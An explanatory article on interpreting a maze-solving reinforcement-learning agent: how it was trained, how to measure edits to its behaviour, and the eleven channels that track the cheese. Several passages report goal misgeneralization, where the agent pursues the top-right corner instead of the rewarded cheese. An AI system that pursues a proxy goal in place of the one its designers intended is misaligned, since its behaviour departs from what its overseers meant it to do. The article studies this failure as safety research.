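# Finding the channels that track the goal in a convolutional maze agent, and testing them by ablation and patching

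## The maze agent, its network and where the cheese was during training

When a trained neural network steers an agent towards a target that appears in different places, some of the values the network computes must depend on the target's location. Finding values that change with the location is easier than proving that they influence the agent. A value can track the target without affecting what the agent does next, so a proof has to involve changing the value and observing the agent's behaviour.

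Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, using a small agent, a cartoon mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. About halfway through its network, they found eleven grids of numbers whose high values follow the cheese. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) had trained the mouse for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which examined agents that learn to pursue something other than what their designers rewarded. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. Some outcomes of its actions bring a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make the actions that led to reward more likely.

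### The maze

The mazes come from Procgen, a suite of sixteen simple video games that Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*. A program builds each level from a number called the seed, so the supply is practically endless and anyone can recreate a particular maze from its seed. Mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares. The game grid is always 25 × 25, and walls fill the rest, so a 3 × 3 maze sits in the middle with eleven squares of wall on every side.

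The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze and can move up, down, left or right, or stay put. Reaching the cheese ends the episode (one run through one maze) and gives a reward of +10, the only reward in the game. Cobbe and colleagues list the same figure as the maximum return for the maze. Langosco and colleagues rescaled rewards during training, so the absolute size of the reward should have had little effect on what the agent learned.

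Reaching the cheese is fairly weak evidence that an agent is seeking it. To find out what score is trivially achievable, Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy with its observations blanked out, and it still averaged about 4 out of 10 on the standard maze game. Since the reward is all or nothing, this policy reached the cheese in roughly 40% of episodes.

The layout of the mazes makes the agent's choices easier to interpret. The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which starts with every cell walled off and removes walls in random order, skipping any wall whose two sides are already connected. The resulting maze has no loops or sealed-off parts, so there is exactly one shortest path between any two squares. The paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner therefore start out the same and split at a single square, called the decision square. The probabilities the agent gives there to the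 move towards the cheese and the move towards the corner show which it favours. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, the maze has no decision square, and the agent's route doesn't show which of the two it is heading for.

### Training with the cheese in one corner

In the standard game the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues first trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner of the maze, then tested it with the cheese at random locations. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the upper right corner. They then trained more agents with the cheese placed at random inside a larger region. Mini and colleagues count fifteen such networks, one for each *n* from 1 to 15, with the cheese on a random free square among the top-right *n* × *n* squares of the maze, though Langosco and colleagues' plot runs to 16. Agents trained with larger regions reach randomly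 placed cheese more often, but Langosco and colleagues found that they keep using location as a stand-in for cheese until the region is quite large.

Training followed a standard recipe using proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves the policy while limiting how far each update can shift the action probabilities. Each agent trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The discount factor was 0.999 per step, so cheese 100 steps away was worth about 90% as much as adjacent cheese, and the agent had only a mild incentive to hurry.

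Cobbe and colleagues had found that Procgen agents overfit badly to small sets of levels and may need as many as 10,000 levels before they do equally well on new ones. This agent trained on ten times that number, so memorized routes are unlikely to explain anything the mouse does. The mazes varied in size, layout and colour, but the cheese was always in the same part of the maze. The position of that part in the image varied, because the generator centres small mazes on the grid, which puts their top-right corners nearer the middle. In the smallest mazes, a 5 × 5 region covers the whole maze.

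Mini and colleagues mainly studied the agent trained with cheese in the 5 × 5 region. They say they chose it because it misgeneralizes, its network is large enough to be hard for a human to understand, and mazes are easy to draw and interpret. The size of the region probably helped as well, because an agent that had only ever seen cheese in one square ignored it elsewhere, which would have left little cheese-seeking to trace. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier forum post by much the same team (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), describes this network as the first and only one they had looked at, so they had not picked it from the fifteen for being unusually easy to interpret.

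### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent continues to act capably in conditions that differ from training, but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its reward specified. Langosco and colleagues call the rewarded goal the intended objective and the apparent one the behavioural objective. They contrast goal misgeneralization with a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. A mouse that navigates an unfamiliar maze to an empty corner is still capable, unlike one that bumps into walls.

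Their formal definition compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. The first treats the mouse as an agent with a goal. It takes every reward function *R* under consideration, asks how probable the trajectory would be for something pursuing *R*, and averages the answers using prior weights η:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$$

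The second explanation, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is a similar average over "devices", which are fixed rules from observation to action with no goal behind them. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if its test reward is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. Langosco and colleagues tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with trajectories generated by rule. The probability of being agent-like was 0.9999 for trajectories that ran straight to the goal's old location and 0.07 for trajectories that mostly wandered at random. They did not do the calculation for the maze agents, so the claim that the mouse misgeneralizes its goal rests on observing its behavior. They say the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

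For this kind of failure to happen, training must be varied enough to produce a robust skill, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but not later. The mouse's training met both conditions, since going to the cheese and going to the top-right required nearly the same moves. The reward did not determine which of these goals the network would learn.

The 5 × 5 agent seems to have learned to seek both the cheese and the top-right corner. When the cheese is outside the region where it was placed during training, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it by on the way to the corner. In one maze that Turner and colleagues show, the mouse comes within three squares of the cheese and still turns away to the corner. Across roughly 5,200 mazes that had a decision square and cheese outside the training region, the mouse reached the cheese about 71% of the time.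 A few distances within the maze partly predict whether the mouse reaches it.

In some mazes, the mouse reaches neither target. In the maze from seed 0, for example, it settles well short of the top-right corner. Turner and colleagues had expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first they dismissed such cases as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals are richer than those two. "Top-right" is therefore a convenient name for a tendency that nobody has fully characterized. The cheese is easier to work with because an experimenter can move or remove it and see what changes.

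### From image to action

The network takes a 64 × 64 colour image of the whole game grid, including padding, and outputs a probability for each move. The image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and each maze square is about two and a half pixels wide. One run from image to probabilities is called a forward pass, and each number computed along the way is called an activation.

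Most of the network's computation consists of convolutions. A convolution slides a small window of learned weights, here three by three, across its input. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the window by the weights and adds up the results. These sums form a new grid, called a channel, and each layer computes many channels, each with its own weights. Since a channel uses the same weights everywhere, a pattern that the cheese produces in one part of the grid will move when the cheese moves. It is therefore unsurprising that some channels follow the cheese, and even a channel that reacted only to yellow would do so.

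Three other operations sit between the convolutions:

- A ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone.
- Max pooling keeps only the largest number in each small neighbourhood and halves the height and width of the grid.
- Residual addition takes the input of a group of layers and adds it to their output, so that the group computes a correction to its input and the original numbers also travel onwards.

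The network's design comes from a reinforcement learning system called IMPALA. The network has three IMPALA blocks, each made of a convolution, a max pooling step and two residual blocks. Each residual block applies ReLU, convolution, ReLU, convolution and residual addition, in that order. Each IMPALA block therefore has five convolutions, which gives the network fifteen convolutional layers. It has about 3.5 million parameters in all.

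Mini and colleagues studied the output of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block. Two earlier pooling steps reduce the image from 64 × 64 to 32 × 32 and then to 16 × 16. The layer they studied has 128 channels of 16 × 16, or 32,768 activations.

| Point in the forward pass | Grid | Convolutions so far | Maze squares per activation, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 64 × 64 | 0 | 0.4 |
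| End of first IMPALA block | 32 × 32 | 5 | 0.8 |
| Studied layer | 16 × 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
| End of second IMPALA block | 16 × 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| End of third IMPALA block | 8 × 8 | 15 | 3.1 |

The last column is 25 divided by the width of the grid. At the studied layer, an activation covers about 1.6 maze squares in each direction and does not line up with any single square. This limits how precisely anyone can read a location from the layer or write one into it.

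The figure describes how the two grids line up. The patch of image that can influence an activation is much larger, because each convolution lets information spread by one more position. The patch is still limited, so activations far from the cheese can hold no information about it. According to Turner and colleagues, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel at this layer, and a cheese in the middle can affect about 100.

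The studied layer comes after a residual addition, with no ReLU in between, so its activations can be negative. The next residual block begins with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero before the convolutions. The negative values can still reach later layers because the block adds its original input to the convolutions' output.

After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one long list. Every operation before this is local, so the linear layer that follows is the first that can combine information from all parts of the maze at once. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (Betley, 2023), a later study of the same network, found that many channels in the last convolutional layer can be plainly interpreted as a direction to move in. Following that direction leads to the cheese when the cheese is inside the 5 × 5 region, but often leads to the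 top-right when the cheese is elsewhere.

The network ends in two small sets of weights, called heads. The value head estimates how much reward is still to come, which PPO needs during training. The policy head produces 15 outputs because all the Procgen games share one set of 15 actions, but in the maze these have only five distinct effects. Three of the outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the other seven do nothing. Adding the probabilities within each group gives the five action probabilities, and the agent samples its move from them.

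The network has no memory, because Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent parts of the original IMPALA design and the input is a single frame. The mouse's action is sampled from probabilities that depend only on the current frame, so an experimenter can place the mouse on any square, run one forward pass and get the same probabilities as if the mouse had walked there.

### Ablation and activation patching

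Ablation removes a component's contribution to a forward pass, for example by setting all 256 activations of a channel to zero, and then runs the remaining layers as usual. If the action probabilities change, the later layers used that component in some way.

Activation patching replaces activations in one forward pass with those recorded in another, such as a run on a different maze. The experimenter chooses what the two mazes have in common, so they can test which information about a maze the activations pass on to the rest of the network.

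In their early write-ups, Turner and colleagues called any edit to the activations a "patch". In April 2023 they added a note that "modification" would have been the better word, since many of their edits add or subtract numbers rather than replace activations with those from another forward pass.

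## Measuring how an edit changes the agent's behaviour

Almost any edit to the studied layer changes the action probabilities slightly somewhere in the maze, so an experimenter needs a measure of behaviour to separate important edits from negligible ones. Different measures can give very different impressions of the same edit. When Mini and colleagues overwrote the cheese-tracking channels with activations from other mazes, the most likely action at the decision square changed in up to 40% of cases, but the average change in action probabilities over all squares was at most about 1.3%. An experimenter who saw both figures before choosing a measure could pick the one that suited their hypothesis.

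If an experimenter selects the channels whose ablation changes a score the most, a large change in that score is no longer independent evidence that the channels matter. It is safer to choose the measure and the set of mazes before editing any channel.

### Drawing the policy as a field of arrows

An experimenter can run one forward pass for each open square, with the mouse placed there, and record the five action probabilities. Ulisse Mini proposed drawing the result as a vector field, with one arrow per square. Writing π(*a* | *s*) for the probability of action *a* when the mouse is on square *s*, the arrow has the components

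$$x(s)=\pi(\text{right}\mid s)-\pi(\text{left}\mid s),\qquad y(s)=\pi(\text{up}\mid s)-\pi(\text{down}\mid s)$$

If the probabilities are 0.6 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.2 for up, 0.05 for down and 0.05 for staying put, the arrow is (0.5, 0.15), which points right and slightly up. Following the arrows from the bottom-left corner roughly shows the mouse's usual route. To see what an edit does, the experimenter draws a second field with the edit in place and subtracts the first from it, square by square. In their original forum post, Mini and colleagues say these fields quickly dispelled their mistaken ideas about the mouse.

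The arrows lose some information, because five probabilities that sum to 1 can vary in four independent ways and an arrow keeps only two numbers. For example, an arrow of length zero can mean that the mouse is certain to stay put, or that it is equally likely to go left and right. An edit that changed the first case into the second would not appear in the field of differences. The team found this acceptable for judging behaviour by eye.

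People also have to compare the fields by eye, which nobody can do reliably for hundreds of them, and publications show only a selected few. The team chose its examples partly for interest and warned that they give a somewhat slanted view, since the mouse reaches the cheese in many mazes that the team left out.

### The choice at the decision square

A single number per maze is easier to compare. The natural choice is the probability of taking the action that leads towards the cheese at the decision square. Computing it requires one forward pass and no random sampling, so a change from 0.75 to 0.10 is entirely due to the edit.

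If the probability is low, the mouse may be heading for the corner, or the edit may have damaged its ability to navigate, so the probability of the corner-ward action is worth recording too. Even if the probability is high, it only covers the first step, and the mouse could still turn back on the next square. The measure also restricts the choice of mazes. Mini and colleagues drew 10,000 random mazes for their behavioural statistics and discarded nearly half, because the maze either had no decision square or had the cheese inside the training region.

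They also counted how often an edit changes the most likely action at the decision square. The resulting percentage is easy to understand, but it depends on a threshold. If the leading action's probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55, the count does not change, although the mouse has become far less predictable. Yet the maze counts in full when two actions swap places at 0.51 and 0.49, which barely affects the mouse's behaviour. The count also ignores whether a switch is towards the cheese or away from it.

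### Averages over all squares

To cover the whole maze, an experimenter can measure the change at every open square and take the average. The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions is total variation distance. For an original policy π and an edited policy π′, the distance at square *s* is

$$D(s)=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{a}\left|\pi'(a\mid s)-\pi(a\mid s)\right|$$

*D* is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the two policies never choose the same action. Mini and colleagues describe their statistic both as the average absolute difference and as total variation. If they averaged over the five actions, their figures equal *D* divided by 2.5, which doesn't affect comparisons between edits.

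The average can be misleading because most squares hardly affect where the mouse ends up. Suppose a maze has 100 open squares, about as many as a 13 × 13 maze has, and an edit changes the agent's behaviour only at the decision square. There, the probability of the cheese-ward action falls from 0.90 to 0.05 and that of the corner-ward action rises from 0.05 to 0.90. The mouse now usually goes to the corner instead of the cheese, but *D* is 0.85 at one square and 0 at the other 99, so the average is only 0.0085. An edit with a *D* of 0.0085 at every square would have the same average and practically no visible effect.

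A commenter under the original post by Mini and colleagues made this objection. Many small changes in unimportant squares could drown out an important one, they wrote, whereas a person looking at a vector field probably takes importance into account without trying. As a remedy, they suggested looking at the stationary distribution of the Markov chain that the policy induces. A Markov chain is a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are the squares, and a matrix *P* holds the probability of moving from each square to each other square in one step. A stationary distribution *d* satisfies

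$$d=dP$$

and assigns each square its share of the mouse's time in the long run. A reversal at the decision square would move much of this time into another branch of the maze, while a change in a dead end that the mouse never enters would barely alter it. The calculation should be cheap, since the forward passes have already supplied the probabilities and most entries of *P* are zero. The commenter proposed multiplying the matrix by itself a few times to approximate the answer.

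The cheese complicates this, because reaching it ends the episode. If the chain stops there, and the mouse has some chance of getting there from every square, the mouse spends all of its long-run time on the cheese square with or without the edit. Sending the mouse back to the start after each episode would avoid the problem.

Mini and colleagues kept the plain average in their paper, though they note that it cannot distinguish many small changes from a few large ones in pivotal places. Their results on this measure were also weaker than they expected. They suspected that they had picked channels with unusually large effects on the action probabilities, which would have inflated the change even when the cheese stayed in the same place.

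### Whether the mouse arrives

The most direct test is a rollout, in which the experimenter lets the mouse run until it reaches the cheese or runs out of time. The result reflects the whole run, including wrong turns and recoveries, but is only a single yes or no. The mouse samples its moves, so the same maze can end differently on a second run. If the mouse reaches the cheese about 71% of the time, the standard error over 100 mazes is 4.5 percentage points, and a five-point drop caused by an edit could easily be mistaken for noise. Over 5,000 mazes, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points. A rollout also gives little indication of where an edit had its effect, and some arrivals are luck, as Cobbe and colleagues showed with a blindfolded policy.

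Normalized path probability is a compromise that needs no sampling. Mini and colleagues introduced it to measure how strongly a policy favours any given square, including squares with no cheese on them. Suppose the shortest path from the start to the target square takes *n* steps, and let $p_k$ be the probability, at step *k*, of the action that continues along the path. The score is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the path:

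$$P_{\text{path}}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

For a path of three steps with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36, and its cube root is about 0.71. If the target is the starting square itself, the score is the probability of staying put.

The product alone is the probability that the agent follows the path to the target without deviating. It shrinks with every step, so distant squares would always look harder to reach. Taking the root removes the effect of path length, so a path with a probability of 0.9 at every step scores 0.9 whether it has three steps or thirty. *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), the forum post that announced the results, describes the score as a rough measure of how likely the policy is to visit a part of the maze.

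Small differences in the score can correspond to large differences in arrival. Two of the edits in a later section average 0.647 and 0.695, which look close. On a path of 20 steps with those scores, the probabilities of an unbroken walk are

$$0.647^{20}\approx 0.00017,\qquad 0.695^{20}\approx 0.00069$$

so the second walk is about four times as likely as the first. Both are tiny, but they understate how often the mouse would get there in the end. A mouse that moves forward with probability 0.7 and otherwise stays put will always arrive if it has enough time, yet it scores only 0.7.

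The score can also be high when the mouse nearly always goes wrong at one junction. If 19 of the 20 steps have a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one has 0.01, the score is about 0.79, higher than either of the averages above, even though the mouse takes the wrong turn at that junction 99 times out of 100. The individual probabilities along the path would show this.

Some squares score well without any edit because they lie on or near the mouse's usual route to the top-right. Mini and colleagues therefore also divide the score after an edit by the score before it. A ratio above 1 means the edit made the walk to that square more likely.

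### How the unedited mouse chooses

If the mouse ignores the cheese after an edit, that is little evidence that the edit worked in a maze where the mouse would have ignored the cheese anyway. Mini and colleagues therefore examined whether features of the maze predict if the unedited mouse reaches the cheese. They used one rollout from each of the 5,239 mazes they kept from the original 10,000. Always predicting that the mouse reaches the cheese was right 71.4% of the time.

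Ten of the eleven features tried were distances between pairs of landmarks (the cheese, the decision square, the top-right square and the top-right region), measured either in a straight line or in steps through the maze. The eleventh was the distance from the cheese to the bottom-left corner of the game grid. Six features, all distances from the cheese to something else, beat 71.4% on their own, and the best reached 77.5%. In each case, a longer distance went with fewer arrivals. The distance from the decision square to the corner did not help by itself.

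The main analysis uses logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of features. An added penalty on the size of the weights pushes those of unhelpful features towards zero. With three distances, the fitted model for the probability *p* of reaching the cheese is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=1.355-1.405\,d_{\text{corner}}-0.577\,d_{\text{steps}}-0.516\,d_{\text{line}}$$

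Here $d_{\text{corner}}$ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, and $d_{\text{steps}}$ and $d_{\text{line}}$ are the path length and straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The distances were presumably rescaled first, since a weight of −1.405 per maze square would mean the agent almost never reaches cheese ten squares from the corner.

| Features in the model | Accuracy |
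|---|---|
| None (always predict cheese) | 71.4% |
| All six predictive distances | 84.1% |
| The three distances above | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without path length to cheese | 81.9% |
| Without straight-line distance to cheese | 81.7% |

Predicting from three distances produces nearly two-fifths fewer errors than the constant guess. Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the mouse samples its moves. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse's goals depend on context, meaning that the features of a maze influence which target it pursues.

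The individual weights are less reliable because the distances are correlated. With correlated features, a problem called multicollinearity, a regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily, and even the sign of a weight may be wrong. The original post by Mini and colleagues included a fourth distance, from the decision square to the 5 × 5 region, whose weight had the opposite sign from what they expected. A commenter warned that correlated features could be responsible, and the team came to regard this weight as an artefact.

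A standard check for collinearity is the variance inflation factor, $1/(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the share of a feature's variance that the other features explain. Mini and colleagues treat values above 4 as a warning. The factors for the six predictive distances ranged from about 5 to 108. Keeping only three of the distances lowers them a great deal, but the path length and straight-line distance to the cheese still have a correlation of 0.886, which alone gives a factor of about 4.7.

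The team therefore relied on whether the signs were stable, and cautioned against reading much into the sizes of the weights. Of the six distances, only the three chosen ones had weights that never changed sign over 2,000 random splits of the data. (The paper's table for this regression gives the weight for straight-line distance to the cheese as +0.523, apparently missing a minus sign.) The paper also reports no sign changes for these three in 200 random subsets of the features, but in the comments under the original post, the team mentioned a few for the distance from cheese to corner.

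The cheese's distance from the corner has the largest effect on accuracy, and the effect is visible in individual mazes. In one example from the original post, the mouse detours four squares for cheese near the corner, while in another it passes up cheese only two squares off its route but further from the corner.

More surprisingly, straight-line distance helped predict the mouse's choice even after accounting for path length. Discounting gives an agent a reason to prefer cheese that is fewer steps away, but not cheese that is merely closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues take this to mean that seeing cheese nearby activates the mouse's pursuit of it. A convolutional network could plausibly work this way, since its early layers combine neighbouring parts of the image whether or not a wall lies between them.

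The evidence for path length is stronger, because the team could compare mazes with different path lengths but the same two straight-line distances. When the path was longer, the mouse was much less likely to choose the cheese at the decision square, so long paths don't reduce arrivals only by giving the mouse more chances to go wrong. The team is more cautious about straight-line distance, because leaving it out lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and including it failed to improve some of the regressions on a second batch of 10,000 mazes.

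Results from other networks in the same training series partly support it. Mini and colleagues fitted the three-distance model to thirteen of these networks, including the 5 × 5 network, using about 550 mazes for each. The weights for path length and for distance from cheese to corner were negative in all thirteen. The weight for straight-line distance to the cheese was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one.

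## Finding channels that follow the cheese

The studied layer has only 128 channels, so one person can look at all of them. The search needs no further training, only a way to move the cheese and redraw the activations:

1. Pick a layer and record its activations on two images of the same maze, one with cheese and one without.
2. Subtract the second set from the first, and move the channels that hardly change to the bottom of the list.
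3. Place the cheese on one square after another, leaving the walls and the mouse alone, and watch each channel.
4. Keep the channels whose high values move with the cheese, and check them in other mazes.

The two images in the first step differ only in the few pixels that show the cheese, so any difference in the activations comes from the cheese. For channel *c* at grid position (*i*, *j*), the difference is

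$$\Delta_c(i,j)=A_c^{\text{cheese}}(i,j)-A_c^{\text{no cheese}}(i,j)$$

Channels can be ranked by the sum of the absolute changes in their activations over the 256 positions. A channel can rank high without following the cheese. One that mainly responds to walls may also change a lot when a patch of floor turns yellow, and only the full grid shows that its highest values stay on the walls.

Mini and colleagues began the search after computing these differences for the whole layer and finding that subtracting them from the activations made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time. Peli Grietzer then went through the channels that this "cheese vector" affected. By then, Ulisse Mini had built a graphical maze editor, and Alexander Turner had built a display of the activations that updated whenever someone changed the maze. Channel 55 looked promising because its activations were positive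 where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. Grietzer and Turner inspected all 128 channels by eye and chose eleven.

Looking through every channel in the layer removed the risk of missing one that the shortlist had wrongly dropped. This would be impractical in a layer with many thousands of channels, so such a channel would go unnoticed there.

### The eleven channels

The cheese-tracking channels are 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Together they hold 2,816 of the layer's 32,768 activations.

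In channel 55, the values are around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 over most of the remaining grid. If the cheese moves left, the positive patch moves left too. The negative area has no obvious pattern, and the team suspected it might be noise. The original post draws positive values in blue and negative ones in red, while the paper draws positive values in red.

The paper's appendix shows each of the eleven channels with the cheese in different places, so readers can judge the channels that the team accepted but not the 117 that it rejected.

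Mini and colleagues infer from the number of tracking channels that the network represents the goal redundantly. The eleven channels carry much the same information, but later layers may not use them in the same way. Ulisse Mini examined some of them with integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each activation contributes to an output. The results suggested that the rest of the network uses channels 55 and 42 very differently, although both visibly follow the cheese.

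### Why following the cheese is weak evidence

Because a convolution applies the same weights at every position, its output moves when its input moves. In one dimension, with weights $w_k$ and an input *x*, the output at position *i* is

$$a(i)=\sum_k w_k\,x(i+k)$$

If the input moves *d* places to the right, the new input is $x'(i)=x(i-d)$, and the new output is

$$a'(i)=\sum_k w_k\,x(i+k-d)=a(i-d)$$

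When the input moves *d* places, the output moves *d* places too. This property, called equivariance, holds for any weights, including random ones. ReLU and residual addition preserve it because they apply the same operation at every position.

A channel can follow the cheese even if later layers don't use it. If all the weights leading out of such a channel were zero, it would follow the cheese just as well, but deleting it would not change the mouse's behavior.

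In the real network, the movement is only approximately equivariant. Two pooling steps reduce the grid by a factor of four, so a shift of the whole image produces an exact shift on the grid only if it is a multiple of four pixels, and even then the edges of the grid can interfere. A maze square is 2.56 pixels wide, so moving the cheese by one square moves it by 0.64 of a grid position, and the peak sometimes jumps to the next position and sometimes stays where it is. The walls do not move with the cheese, so its surroundings change, and the patch of high values can change shape as a result.

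The layer's depth only loosely limits where a channel can respond to the cheese. Cheese in the middle of the image can affect a block of roughly 10 × 10 activations, which spans about sixteen maze squares each way. This keeps a channel's response in the general neighbourhood of the cheese but doesn't force it to peak on the cheese.

Channel 55 is therefore more precise than its position in the network requires. Its high values are also at the cheese and not along the walls, although the cheese takes up only one of the 625 squares on the game grid. Earlier layers must have separated cheese from walls and floor to some extent. This is mild evidence that the distinction was useful during training, but a bright colour that appears nowhere else in the image might be easy to separate even without training.

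Showing that a channel tracks the cheese also doesn't establish what kind of information it carries. Under the original post, a commenter asked Mini and colleagues why they described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese, when it could just encode a belief about where the cheese is. One reply defined the motivation as whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a place that tracks the cheese. By that definition, changing where the mouse "thinks" the cheese is would change its motivation. A picture of the activations can't show whether a channel meets this definition, because it doesn't show whether the channel helps attract the mouse.

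### Choosing the layer

A channel that follows the cheese in an early layer may only be detecting yellow. Near the end of the convolutions, the grid is coarser, and the direction channels that Betley found there don't necessarily peak at the cheese. A middle layer is a reasonable compromise when looking for channels that track the cheese's location.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) looked at earlier layers of what appears to be the same network. In the first convolutional layer, they found channels that respond to walls, paths and corners, but none that clearly singled out the mouse or the cheese. In a convolutional layer that they place in the next IMPALA block, they found several channels that peaked near the mouse, but none that peaked similarly at the cheese.

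The second observation may confuse the mouse with the cheese. The text puts the mouse in the top-right corner, but the caption describes the same channels as identifying the region around the cheese. The mouse normally starts in the bottom-left corner, and in training the cheese was always near the top-right. If the picture shows an ordinary training maze, the caption is correct and these channels respond to the cheese. However, Trim and Grayston did put the mouse in the top-right corner in some of their other tests. Elsewhere they describe how the pixels of the mouse fall into scattered groups, and then call them cheese pixels. Running the network on a maze with the mouse and cheese far apart would show which one these channels respond to.

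Even if the text is correct, the early layers must contain, in some form, whatever channel 55 encodes about the cheese, because the studied layer receives all its information through them. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may ignore the cheese at this stage because the cheese always appeared in a similar place during training, or that recognizing it may take deeper layers that combine more context. The second explanation fits better with the finding that eleven channels follow the cheese deeper in the network.

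An experimenter can also compare layers with a linear probe, a weighted sum of a layer's activations fitted to predict some fact about the input. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, applies this method to another Procgen game, Heist. The agent has to collect up to three coloured keys in a fixed order and then a gem. Its network is similar to the mouse's but smaller, with five convolutional layers. Probes for the object the agent should fetch next were 20.0% accurate in the first of the layers tested, 96.6% in the second and 99.3% in the third. Probes for the direction of movement were most accurate, at 67.3%, in a much later layer, after the convolutions.

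A similar set of probes for the position of the cheese would give a firmer reason for choosing one layer of the maze network over another. But probing, like tracking, can pick up information that the network never uses.

### Single channels or combinations

The cheese could also be visible in a combination of channels without standing out in any one of them. Such a combination is a direction in the space of channels, and an experimenter can turn it into a new grid by taking the same weighted sum at every position:

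$$s(i,j)=\sum_{c=1}^{128} v_c\,A_c(i,j)$$

A single channel is the special case in which one weight $v_c$ is 1 and the others are 0. The next convolution also takes weighted sums of channels, so the network could use such combinations.

Trim and Grayston found something like this in the first convolutional layer. They treated each of its positions as a point with 64 coordinates, one for each channel, and grouped similar points. They could then match each group to the mouse, the cheese, straight paths or corners, although no single channel was specific to the cheese. One clustering method put the mouse's pixels in groups of their own, and another mixed them with unrelated pixels. Trim and Grayston corrected mistakes by hand.

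When they tried the same approach on the layer that contains channel 55, the groups were hard to interpret. One method put many of the positions into a single group and each of the others into a group of its own. (Their captions name a convolution inside the residual block, but the text refers to the block's output, so the pictures could show either.) This failure is weak evidence about how the layer represents cheese, because one image provides only 256 points in 128 dimensions at this layer, compared with 4,096 points in 64 dimensions at the first layer. That is very few for finding clusters. Pooling the activations from many mazes would be a fairer test.

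One reason to expect individual channels to be meaningful is that the ReLU after the studied layer acts on each channel separately. Replacing the channels with mixtures of them would change which values the ReLU cuts off, and therefore what the network computes, so the channels are not an arbitrary choice of coordinates. However, the residual connection also carries the layer's values forward without the ReLU, and mixtures would work equally well on that path.

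The Heist agent shows why relying on single channels may not work in every agent. A study of it put each of the four objects in turn at the same place in a T-shaped maze and recorded the average activation of every channel as the agent walked towards the object. The first convolutional layer had channels that detected one kind of object, including five for the blue key, five for the red key and three for the gem. In two later layers, however, the same channels were active for all four objects, at different levels, and the curves for different objects had average correlations of 0.956 and 0.931. In some channels, strongly negative values marked the regions that the agent still had to visit. A search that kept only channels with high values at the target would have missed these, and testing only one object would not have revealed that the activation level distinguishes the objects. The mouse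 had only one kind of target, so it did not need to distinguish targets in this way.

In 2026 several groups reopened the same question for language models. Many researchers had given up on interpreting single neurons, the hidden units between the layers of weights, because a neuron often responds to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping combinations of them. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a much longer list.

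In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata (October 2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the directions from sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study for Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

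Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the model's output, which can differ. One neuron they describe promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper, but an automated description of when the neuron activates did not mention the name. Similarly, a channel that is active wherever there is cheese could affect the agent's output in ways that its activations don't reveal.

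The sparsity results are still in dispute. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, kept only the most active neurons for each piece of text and switched off the others. Their sparsity figures come from one model, where keeping about 8% of the tested neurons raised the prediction error by 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, held the rise in error at the same level in 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In one family, the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

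These findings concern a different kind of network. Cammarata's essay also covers convolutional networks, but those classify photographs rather than choose actions. The language-model neurons are hidden units inside a block, and their outputs are added to a running total that passes from layer to layer. The mouse's channel 55 is part of such a total, so it is more like one coordinate of that total than like a neuron. The new results make it more reasonable to start with single units, but they cannot show that channels are the right units in the maze network.

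### Judging by eye or by a score

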